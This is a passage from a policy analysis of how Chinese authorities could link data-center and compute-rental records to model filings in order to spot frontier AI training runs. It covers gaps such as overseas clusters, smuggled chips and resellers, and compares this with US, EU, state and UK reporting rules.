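Suppose a start-up rents 5,000 P in January and February, its readings stay flat day and night, and in June its name appears on the CAC's list with a new model. An official who compared the records would have a strong case that the start-up rented the capacity to train that model. The official could rule out most other companies on the list by their capacity, since a company with 50 P would need almost 16 years for the same run. The filing date helps to distinguish training a new model from running a popular service that needs many machines.

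The comparison works best for developers that rent under the same legal name they use for filing. Officials would miss a company that leases through a subsidiary unless they also knew who owned the subsidiary. They would also miss models that developers never offer to the Chinese public, and there may be many of these. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese news site 36kr that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing in May 2024. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

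Some local officials already have records of both computing use and model filings for the companies they subsidise. The city of Beijing asks companies applying for computing vouchers for proof of filing. It had 216 filed models in February 2026, few enough to check by hand. But the city uses the filing as a condition for payment, and its rules don't provide for a search for large training runs.

Nationally, the CAC has the filings, while MIIT and the NDRC run the computing platforms. MIIT helped issue the 2022 algorithm rules, and the CAC helped issue the 2023 computing power plan. But the filing guides describe no step in which the CAC checks a developer against data center records, and the published accounts of MIIT's monitoring mention no comparison with the list of models.

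The agencies could try this without a new system. There are only about a thousand filed services and a few dozen clusters of 10,000 accelerators, so officials could compare the names in two spreadsheets if they could get the customers' names from the data centers.

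## What the records miss

Officials can match names only for machines that somebody has recorded. Outside researchers have tried to count China's AI chips without using government figures, and their totals give a rough idea of how much hardware the official count could be missing.

### Outside counts of China's chips

China had 1.88 million P of AI capacity at the end of March 2026, CGTN reported, which is about the combined speed of 1.9 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrives at 2.8 million. On the face of it, a third of China's computing power is missing from the state's figures. But ChinaTalk also counts machines outside China. It adds up the chips by how Chinese companies got access to them:

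| Source of the chips | Estimate, in H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows total 1.82 million, slightly less than the official figure. ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit precision and Chinese officials use 16-bit, but this hardly affects the result because most AI chips double their speed when the precision is halved. An A800 therefore counts as just under a third of an H100 at either precision.

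The official count could be incomplete despite the close match. The three domestic estimates add up to 1.1 million at the low ends of their ranges and 3 million at the high ends. Errors in the official figure could also cancel out if two owners reported some machines and nobody reported others.

ChinaTalk's numbers fit the official growth rate less well. Officials reported 788 EFLOPS in mid-2025. By then Chinese companies had bought nearly all the legal foreign chips in the table, and smugglers had brought in another 140,000 during 2024. Subtracting those chips from the official total leaves fewer than 190,000 H100s' worth of Chinese and newly smuggled chips, although Huawei had been shipping its Ascend 910B and 910C since early 2024.

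Official capacity then rose by 802 EFLOPS in six months, the equivalent of about 802,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that 312,000 H100s were smuggled in during 2025. Even if all of them arrived in the second half of the year, Chinese makers would have had to supply the equivalent of the other 490,000, more than half the total in their row of the table. Some of the doubling therefore probably came from older hardware that owners had only just switched on or reported.

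In a second estimate for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino calculated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100s. Because this method doesn't show where the chips are, the total includes whatever companies rent abroad. The two writers compared results only after finishing, which makes the agreement more impressive, but ChinaTalk considers the number accurate only to within a factor of ten.

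The official figure has also led to a claim of hidden capacity. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post report, compares the figure with the country's machines on the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. It mentions experts who see a possible "dark pool" of computing power.

Most of the factor of 6,000 comes from how the comparison was made. The Top500 tests machines at a much higher precision, at which China's total would shrink to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS, according to the report. That is still hundreds of times the Top500 figure, but AI data centers have little reason to enter a supercomputer ranking. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, also says China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The "dark" capacity is missing from a foreign list, but MIIT had counted it and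 published the total.

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, counts sites instead of chips. Strider searched public Chinese sources for data centers described as intelligent computing or supercomputing centers and announced before March 2025. It found 207 with Chinese owners, 106 of them operating. The 184 with a stated capacity totaled over 750 EFLOPS.

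Strider's total is close to the official 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, but it includes centers that had only been announced, so Strider must have found considerably less working capacity than the government did. The search terms probably explain part of the difference, because a cloud company that fills one hall of an ordinary data center with accelerators may never call it an intelligent computing center.

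### Clusters that companies keep for themselves

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own many of the machines they train on, but they also run apps and cloud services, and how many accelerators each keeps for its own models isn't public. Their spending gives an idea of the scale. Tencent's capital spending was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 16% more than a year earlier, according to 中国证券报. If a third of that went on accelerators at 250,000 yuan each, roughly what an H200 cost the previous autumn, Tencent bought the equivalent of 43,000 in three months, more than four times as many as in the earlier example's cluster.

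Whether MIIT's automated monitoring covers these clusters depends on which companies count as "key computing power companies" in its January notice. 中国电子报, the ministry's own newspaper, doesn't name them. The large internet companies are obvious candidates because they own a lot of hardware and already need telecom licences from MIIT for their cloud businesses. The newspaper expects the monitoring to help each company adjust its supply of computing power, which would suit a company like Alibaba. But the state telecom carriers fit the description just as well, and MIIT could reach its target with them and a few data center companies.

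The press reports on the September conference, including one by the news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), cover the provinces but not companies such as Tencent, so it remains unknown whether Tencent's own clusters send anything to the ministry.

If they do, they most likely report only capacity, since the notice concerns data on resources. For a private cluster, that would still answer three of the five questions, because the owner is also the user.

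The official would then not know how much computing power was used or for what. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told 中国证券报 that the company's internal demand includes training multimodal models, running finished ones, labelling data and processing audio and video. A capacity figure for Tencent would cover all of these uses together.

A large training run in such a cluster would show up in the building's electricity use, and the annual energy inspection form could list "AI training" as its purpose. MIIT could learn much more about who trains models by adding two numbers to the automated report: how many accelerators the company uses itself, and how many of those are training models. Only a few companies own clusters large enough for this to matter, so the paperwork would be light. The companies would have more reason to object to the disclosure than to the paperwork, since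 a competitor could learn a lot from the numbers.

### Machines in other countries

Computing power rented abroad may be the largest gap in the records. ChinaTalk estimates it at about a million H100s, more than its estimate for any domestic source, and one percent of that would be enough for the 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example.

The estimate is the middle result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and adds the values up. The largest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Others are Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and rented machines in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. ChinaTalk then multiplies the sum to allow for deals that nobody has discovered, so part of the million is a guess. When ChinaTalk asked the four big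 American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, none would answer.

A developer can run a whole training job in Johor, where the accelerators exchange their corrections over local cables and only the data, instructions and results cross the border. Citing the delay over long distances, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, but that objection applies only if a developer splits one run between Beijing and Johor. A reader's comment under the article makes a similar point and suggests that rules on exporting Chinese user data are the bigger obstacle. Those rules matter less for a model trained mainly on public text.

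China's registers are not designed to include machines abroad. The surveys cover data centers in a given city, and MIIT monitors computing power province by province. Yet the government has encouraged companies to build abroad, and Strider and SCSP point out that the 2023 action plan called for computing facilities in countries that take part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. The 207 centers in Strider's data include one in Jakarta and one near Manila, and the computing company 九章云极 also runs a site in Indonesia.

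An official in Beijing might first notice a training run abroad when the developer files a large new model and no data center in China has a record of renting out enough capacity to train it. Payments to foreign cloud companies would be another clue. The government could close this gap by requiring companies to report the computing power they use worldwide. China has more power over ByteDance's head office than Malaysia or the United States does, but those two countries can inspect the machines abroad.

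### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100s would be a quarter of the hardware inside China, but it is the least certain of the domestic figures. The 140,000 for 2024 comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose own range runs from about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk simulated 2025 itself and first got 240,000. It raised that estimate by 30%, to 312,000, after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

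Smuggled chips may still appear in Chinese records. Smuggling them breaks American export rules, so the buyer has a reason to keep quiet abroad but much less reason to hide the chips from a Chinese ministry. The joint survey of spring 2025 included questions on how many chips a site had and what share were made in China, and a company could answer both without explaining how it got the foreign ones.

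Beijing's own restrictions have since given owners a reason to hide smuggled chips. A company whose data center received state money may not be allowed to install foreign chips, and one that needs approval to import H200s would be unwise to declare that it already has some. Owners may therefore be leaving a growing share of smuggled chips out of the records, though no figure exists.

Electricity is the best check, because 10,000 undeclared H100s would add about 13 megawatts to a site's load. An inspector would notice that in a building declared as holding ordinary servers, but might miss it in a large AI center with many declared accelerators. Counting the chips on site would show whether any were undeclared. Under Xiamen's manual, each accelerator already gets an ID, which officials could compare with the maker's serial number. Owners of smuggled chips also have trouble keeping large clusters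 running, because Nvidia won't service the chips.

### Military and classified sites

There is no credible public estimate of the Chinese military's AI computing capacity. Strider and SCSP found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centers had documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. These numbers don't show how much of the capacity is military, because a supplier of cooling equipment counts the same as the owner of a large center, and American sanctions also cover big commercial companies such as Huawei.

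Strider also worked from public announcements, so its list would omit a secret site. The list does show that civilian centers can have military customers. Ordinary surveys would include such a center's location and chips, but not the customer or the purpose. City platforms are unlikely to get those details, because contracts containing classified information are not eligible for Beijing's voucher scheme.

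Outside observers might notice a wholly military center as a large power connection with no commercial owner, or as a batch of Chinese chips that nobody can trace to a known buyer. For the state, this gap differs from the others because the military presumably knows what it owns. A civilian official compiling a list of model developers could fill the gap only if a higher authority ordered the military to share that information, and the armed forces would have good reason to resist.

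### Runs spread over several providers

The records can miss a developer even when they list every machine. Fang Lei, the chairman of 九章云极, suggested in June 2026 that a developer of base models can rent capacity from competing providers and use its own software to combine it. Each provider then sees only the part of the work that runs on its own machines.

The developer could use the providers one after another. To move a half-trained model, it has to copy the parameters and the running averages that the training software keeps for each of them, about 14 bytes per parameter in a common setup. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is 1.4 terabytes. On a line of 100 gigabits a second, the transfer takes

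1.4 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^11 = 112 seconds.

So a developer could train for ten days at each of three providers and lose almost no time switching between them. But each provider would still have a customer using 10,000 accelerators around the clock, which is hard to overlook even if it lasts only ten days.

Using three providers at the same time hides the scale better, since each sees only about 3,300 accelerators. It's also much harder, because long-distance lines slow the exchange of corrections. At a trade fair in Shanghai in June 2026, Huawei showed a system for linking distant data centers that it said keeps more than 98% of their computing efficiency. Fang argued that linking scattered sites is the way around the limits of Chinese chips. Huawei and Fang both have something to sell, but if they're even partly right, the method will spread for ordinary commercial reasons, even if nobody is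 trying to hide.

An official with hourly readings from all three providers could look for customers whose loads start, pause and stop together. It would be simpler to require every provider to report customers by credit code, as Xiamen's manual does, and add up the totals nationally. 九章云极 has introduced a unit that would suit this. It bills customers for the computing they use in units of 312 teraflops (0.312 P) for one hour, or 1.1 × 10^18 operations. If the bills reflect the calculations the chips actually carry out, the 10^25 FLOP run would appear as about 9 million units, however many sites it used.

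### Resellers

Adding up the computing power rented under each credit code doesn't show who uses it when the customer on record is a middleman. Suppose a cloud company rents 5,000 P from a data center and passes it on to 50 start-ups. The data center reports one very large customer, which an official might mistake for a frontier developer. Conversely, a frontier developer could rent 500 P from each of ten resellers and appear in none of the data centers' reports.

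How much of the market works this way is unknown. It may be a lot, since more than 20 dispatch organisations, whose business is sending work to other owners' machines, have joined the national trial platform. Resellers have to register at MIIT's interconnection nodes, so these would be the natural place to record the final user, but the node scheme doesn't explicitly require that.

The police can get around the problem by following the contracts from the data center down to the developer, since each cloud company in the chain has to identify its own customers. But that works only one case at a time, so for routine use MIIT could require resellers to pass the final user's credit code up the chain. Resellers would object to this, because a data center that knew who their customers were could offer those customers a better price directly.

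### Rankings that can't all be right

Even honest records are of limited use if cities measure different things. In April 2026, the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou's AI computing power ranks 2nd in China* (2026) put the city's AI capacity at 56 EFLOPS. Shanghai had passed 120,000 P, or 120 EFLOPS, in January, according to Zhu's *Shanghai's AI Computing Power Hits 120,000P* (2026). Hohhot has 125,000 P, 96% of it for AI, according to Lian (2026) in a newspaper of the national statistics bureau. By these figures, both cities have more than twice Hangzhou's AI capacity, so Hangzhou can't be second.

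The figures could all have been reported honestly. Hangzhou may measure computing power at a higher numerical precision, which gives a lower figure for the same machines, or it may leave out certain owners or sites. Hohhot's total probably includes data centers that serve companies in Beijing, and some ranking may have excluded those centers. But Hangzhou is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, so an official looking for model developers would want to know what its 56 EFLOPS covers.

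Anyone who added up all the provinces' published figures and compared the sum with the national total would see the differences. MIIT could prevent them by publishing each city's capacity at FP16, along with its number of accelerators. This would also make the figures harder to inflate, because an inspector can count accelerators, and each one needs a known amount of power.

### Separate ministries

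Some of the information one office lacks is in another office's files, such as the list of filed models, the voucher applications and developers' stated reasons for importing Nvidia's chips. An official with all of these could name many of China's large developers and estimate what they train on.

In its report on the September conference, Xinhua said that MIIT's monitoring had broken down regional barriers and opened up "data silos". In context, this refers to provinces that used to keep separate figures, not to the NDRC or the cyberspace regulator being able to search MIIT's database. The ministries can cooperate when they have a reason to, as they did for the joint survey of 2025. But some office would first have to want a list of model developers and have the authority to ask the others for their data.

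### Asking the companies directly

The records may matter little if the state can simply ask companies what they are training. China has only a few dozen clusters of 10,000 accelerators, and most belong to companies that depend on official goodwill. The Communist Party has committees inside the big internet companies, ministries control their licences and chip imports, and the state owns the telecom carriers. A senior official who wanted to know what Alibaba was training could call the company. On this view, a national register of customers would be an expensive way to learn what officials could find out in about twenty conversations.

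Officials use this kind of access. Trivium China (2026) reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in mid-May 2026 to check progress on the network. MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many of Nvidia's workstation cards they planned to buy, and apparently didn't need a new regulation to do so. A company that wants permission to import 10,000 H200s has a strong reason to answer truthfully.

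The argument is persuasive for the largest companies, including their private clusters and the machines they rent in Malaysia, which no Chinese register covers. It is weaker for developers that officials haven't heard of. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and a ministry looking for the country's leading AI companies would not have looked there first. A start-up that combines capacity from several resellers would be just as easy to overlook, and officials would need records to know that they should call it.

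An official who calls companies once a year will miss most training runs, since a run may last only 29 days, as in the earlier example. Two companies may also mean different things by "training". Without logs or meter readings, officials can't check what companies tell them, and they may not pass it on to the next ministry.

Above all, someone has to ask companies about the models they are training. The reported requests to ByteDance and Alibaba were about chips the companies wanted to buy. There is no public account of an official asking either company how large a model it was training or how much computing the run would take.

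## How reporting in the United States and Europe compares

American officials have asked companies about the models they were training. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very large AI models. It did so under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024).

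### The American register that never opened

Under the draft, an American company would have to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have to report acquiring or building a cluster with a top speed above 10^20 operations a second and links faster than 300 gigabits a second. The company would email BIS every quarter, and BIS would send back questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would cover the company's training activities, who owns the model's parameters and how they are protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The executive order also called for companies to report the location and total computing power of their clusters.

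A speed of 10^20 operations a second is 100,000 P, not far below the capacity of all Shanghai in January 2026. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a cluster of that speed finishes a 10^26 run in 29 days, so the two thresholds are consistent. MIIT's register starts at sites with room for about 192 accelerators, roughly one five-hundredth of that capacity. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 qualified. A register that short is easy to read, but it leaves out developers until they are among the largest in the world.

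The draft defined its units more carefully than Xiamen's manual does. It excluded the higher speed that chips reach by skipping zeros, and it counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. But it didn't specify the numerical precision, so about 50,000 H100s running at FP8 would reach the same threshold as 100,000 running at FP16.

The most useful part was the requirement to report plans. A notice due on 15 April had to include plans up to 15 October, so BIS would normally have learned of a training run before it started. The duty also extended to American companies' foreign branches, so it would have covered some machines abroad, which China's surveys miss.

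President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* refers to it as repealed, and there is no sign that BIS issued a final version of the reporting rule. The draft relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to demand information from companies for national defense. As long as Congress keeps renewing that power, another administration could send out the survey again without a new law.

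The federal government has since asked developers to cooperate instead. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). An assessment just before release may reveal a great deal about a model, but it takes place after the training run has ended.

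### Checking who rents

The 2024 reporting rule relied on developers to report themselves. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed getting information from the companies that rent out the machines. The scheme is modeled on banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Cloud companies would do the same for customers above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) expanded the proposal so that cloud companies would also secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers say about their use, and help enforce the rules.

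A provider already needs to know who the customer is and how much computing they use in order to bill them. The provider can count accelerators and hours without reading the customer's data.

The US government came close to adopting part of this. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they keep it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the duty would also apply to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Chinese records are weak on resellers.

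Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training runs. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty covered any transaction that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. It applied if the provider knew of such a transaction or was aware of a high probability of one, so a provider couldn't avoid it by not looking. Unlike Xiamen's manual, which covers every customer, the proposal covered only foreigners, so an American start-up could have rented any number of accelerators without appearing in a report.

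*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule seems to have followed. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and Trump repealed only the one from 2023. The other, which he signed in the last days of his first term, directs the department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, so those checks still have a legal basis. The reports on training would probably need a new one.

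If the US government wanted reports from cloud providers, it would have only a few companies to deal with. Jernite and colleagues put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 84% of the American cloud market in late 2024. In China, Alibaba has the largest AI cloud business, but ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu also have substantial ones.

### Export rules that ask for names

Export controls do require some companies to name their customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials review licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China. An applicant has to show that the buyer will screen its own customers. It also has to list the remote users that are located in China or seven other places, or have a parent company there. If a Chinese cloud company wants H200s to rent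 out, the American government may receive a list of its Chinese customers. The press summaries of MIIT's automated monitoring mention no such list.

A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers machines that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls in this way.

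The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centers have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, whereas Xiamen's credit codes alone don't identify a subsidiary's parent company.

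According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An accelerator that delivers 1 P at FP16 has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 accelerators.

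These would need more than a year to complete the 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the 2024 draft would have. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A developer that rents 700 accelerators from each of several unconnected providers may still fall outside the rule.

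An American rule now covers the machines that Chinese companies rent in Johor, which no Chinese register covers. Data centers that already supply these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions. Licence applications could give BIS a better list of Chinese developers' foreign clusters than any office in Beijing has. But the rule is meant to limit this business, and data centers that comply by turning Chinese customers away will not need to apply.

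The rule is also hard to apply without knowing what the computing is for, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. ByteDance runs an enormous recommender system and also trains large models, so a provider that relies on the exemption needs to know which of the two its customer is doing.

The rule seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, since it applies to exports and transfers abroad. The abandoned cloud proposal would have covered a Chinese developer that rents machines in Virginia. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in 2024 BIS also offered foreign data centers advance approval to receive chips, but that the centers might have to admit American inspectors and limit what they supply to countries of concern.

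### The states regulate developers

The federal government doesn't require companies to report training runs, but three states have made rules for the companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

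New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue limit and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It comes closest to a register because it requires large developers to register with the state. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

An official learns from these laws who trains the largest models, but very little about how. A company that registers in New York as a frontier developer in effect confirms that it has used more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more. California doesn't require developers to report where the machines are or who owns them, and cloud companies don't have to report their customers. A developer with large training runs but little revenue, such as DeepSeek in its early days, would not face the heavier duties.

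Unlike China's filing system, California's summaries of internal risks can cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

### Europe asks for the number

The European Union requires developers to report large training runs, a requirement the United States has dropped. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. According to the act's recitals, developers can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance. The example run used so far is exactly at this threshold.

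The developer must also record the computing power, training time and energy used to train the model, and show the record to the Commission on request. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, developers can calculate the total computing power from either the hardware or the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, much closer than an outside official could get from Xiamen's data.

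The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

These duties apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market. If Alibaba trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and released it in Europe, it would have to tell the European Commission that the model was over the threshold, and the Commission could ask for the total training compute. The published guides to China's own filing don't clearly require that figure. The European duties normally don't cover a model that never reaches the European market or one built purely for military use.

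Data center owners in the EU report to a separate database every year. The Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation under it cover sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those that serve only defense and civil protection. That is enough power for 49 servers with eight H100s each, or 392 accelerators, about twice the size at which a site enters MIIT's register. Owners report the site's location, operator, installed power, electricity and water use, and share of renewable energy.

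The database publishes totals and keeps individual entries confidential, though the directive also requires owners to publish their own figures, except for trade secrets. Owners don't have to report who their tenants are or how many accelerators a building holds. Officials in Brussels would therefore face the same problem as those in Beijing. They may have a developer's name and the size of its training run in one file and the building's electricity use in another, but no customer name to connect the two.

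The United Kingdom treats data centers mainly as infrastructure that has to keep working. The government declared them critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would cover data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the center only for itself. Operators would have to give a regulator basic information and report serious incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours. One megawatt is enough for almost 800 H100s, so the bill would cover every site that matters for frontier training, but neither the bill nor the 2024 designation requires operators to report what the accelerators are used for.

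### A building or a training run

Chinese registers start with a building, while most American and European AI rules start with a training run. An inspector can use an electricity meter to check a threshold set in racks, and the threshold hardly ages, because a big cluster will need a lot of power whatever chips it contains. A threshold set in FLOP identifies the companies that matter, but it relies on the developer's own calculation and has to be adjusted as computing gets cheaper. In September 2024, BIS thought that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. MIIT now wants to see clusters in China that could exceed that amount in a month.

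The Chinese and American purposes overlap. Chinese officials say they want to fill idle machines and plan new ones. Under the American draft rule of 2024, BIS would have asked companies about safety tests, but the rule was legally also an industrial survey. BIS justified it by saying it needed to know whether American companies could supply AI models for defense. Export controls also have mixed aims. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes them as increasingly a tool of foreign policy and not primarily of national security. Only the European rules, the American state rules and the voluntary American steps deal mainly with the dangers of the models.

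On paper, Xiamen's system goes further than Egan and Heim proposed, because it has no lower limit on a customer's size. Shanghai's voucher forms also include the names of the models. No Western government routinely collects similar information from cloud companies.

But both cover only a small part of the country's computing, and the national monitoring seems to concern the machines themselves. More importantly, no published Chinese rule sets a size of training run at which officials must act. Under the European act, a provider whose training run crosses 10^25 FLOP must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. If a customer in Xiamen crossed that threshold, the platform would record only high use of the data center.

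The usual reply to the claim is that Chinese data serve only utilization and subsidies. This is therefore right about what officials are known to do, but weaker as a prediction. Officials already have names and hourly readings, so they could add a threshold with a short notice and a small software change. They could also have internal triggers that China doesn't publish. The United States would have to build the reporting first, although that might not take long either, because three companies hold most of the market. The evidence suggests that Europe is further than China from having the data but nearer to having a use for them.

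### Surveillance and secrets

A list of everyone who rents accelerators would be valuable to a government that wanted to watch universities, newspapers or political opponents. Hourly readings also show when those customers work and how hard. This objection is strongest in China, where the police face little independent oversight. It also applies to the American cloud proposal, which would have required every foreign customer to prove its identity, however little computing power it rented. American investigators can already subpoena basic records on a particular customer, so routine reports would mainly add information about people who aren't under suspicion.

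A high reporting threshold is the best answer to concerns about surveillance. The 2024 reporting rule would have affected at most 15 large companies, and very few people would feel watched. The need to track frontier training doesn't justify Xiamen's lack of a minimum, because a customer with ten accelerators would need almost 80 years to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run.

Developers worry more about competitors. From six months' notice of a training run, a rival could learn when the next model is coming and roughly how large it is. The American draft would have kept the information confidential unless the president decided that withholding it was contrary to national defense. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and California exempts incident reports and risk summaries from its public records law. China's Data Security Law likewise requires state bodies to keep confidential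 any business secrets they learn in their work. But some Chinese platforms belong to competitors of the providers that report to them, and secrecy rules for officials can't fully protect those providers.

A company that objects to a rule has different options in each place. BIS had to publish its drafts and invite comments, and an American company can challenge a final rule in court. In Europe, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, ask for a reassessment later, and challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Chinese companies can sue government bodies too, but a verbal instruction about chips gives them little to challenge in court, and they may soon need the same ministry's approval. American companies face government pressure too. Jernite and colleagues point to federal contract disputes and national-security designations in 2026 that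 affected Anthropic and OpenAI, and argue that pressure on one or two such companies can spread through the industry.

### The five questions side by side

| System and status | Who reports, and from what size | Where | What | Who | How much | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule, 2024 draft, not in force | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of clusters above 10^20 a second | Location of cluster | Total computing power | Developer or cluster owner | Above or below 10^26, with follow-up questions | Training |
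| US cloud-customer rule, 2024 draft, not in force | Cloud providers, for foreign customers | Not the aim | Not the aim | Verified customer | No general usage report | Training of models useful for cyberattacks |
| US export rules, in force | Licence applicants; for remote access, above 12,000,000 TPP | Destination of the chips | Type of chip | Remote users and their parent companies | Capacity supplied | Partly, through the recommender exemption |
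| California, in force; New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Developers; above 10^26 operations in California | No | No | Developer | Only that it passed the threshold | Frontier models |
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Developer | Training compute and time, on request | Training |
| EU energy database, in force | Data centers from 500 kW | Yes | Installed power | Owner and operator | Electricity for the whole site | No |
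| UK bill, introduced 2025 | Data centers from 1 MW, or 10 MW for own use | Yes | Basic site information | Operator | No | No |
| China, several systems | Data centers above 100 standard racks (250 kW); some providers and subsidised customers | Yes | Capacity, number of chips and share made in China | Owner; customers in Xiamen's design and in voucher claims | Hourly readings in Xiamen's design; logs in Shanghai's voucher claims | Voucher claims and some energy inspections |
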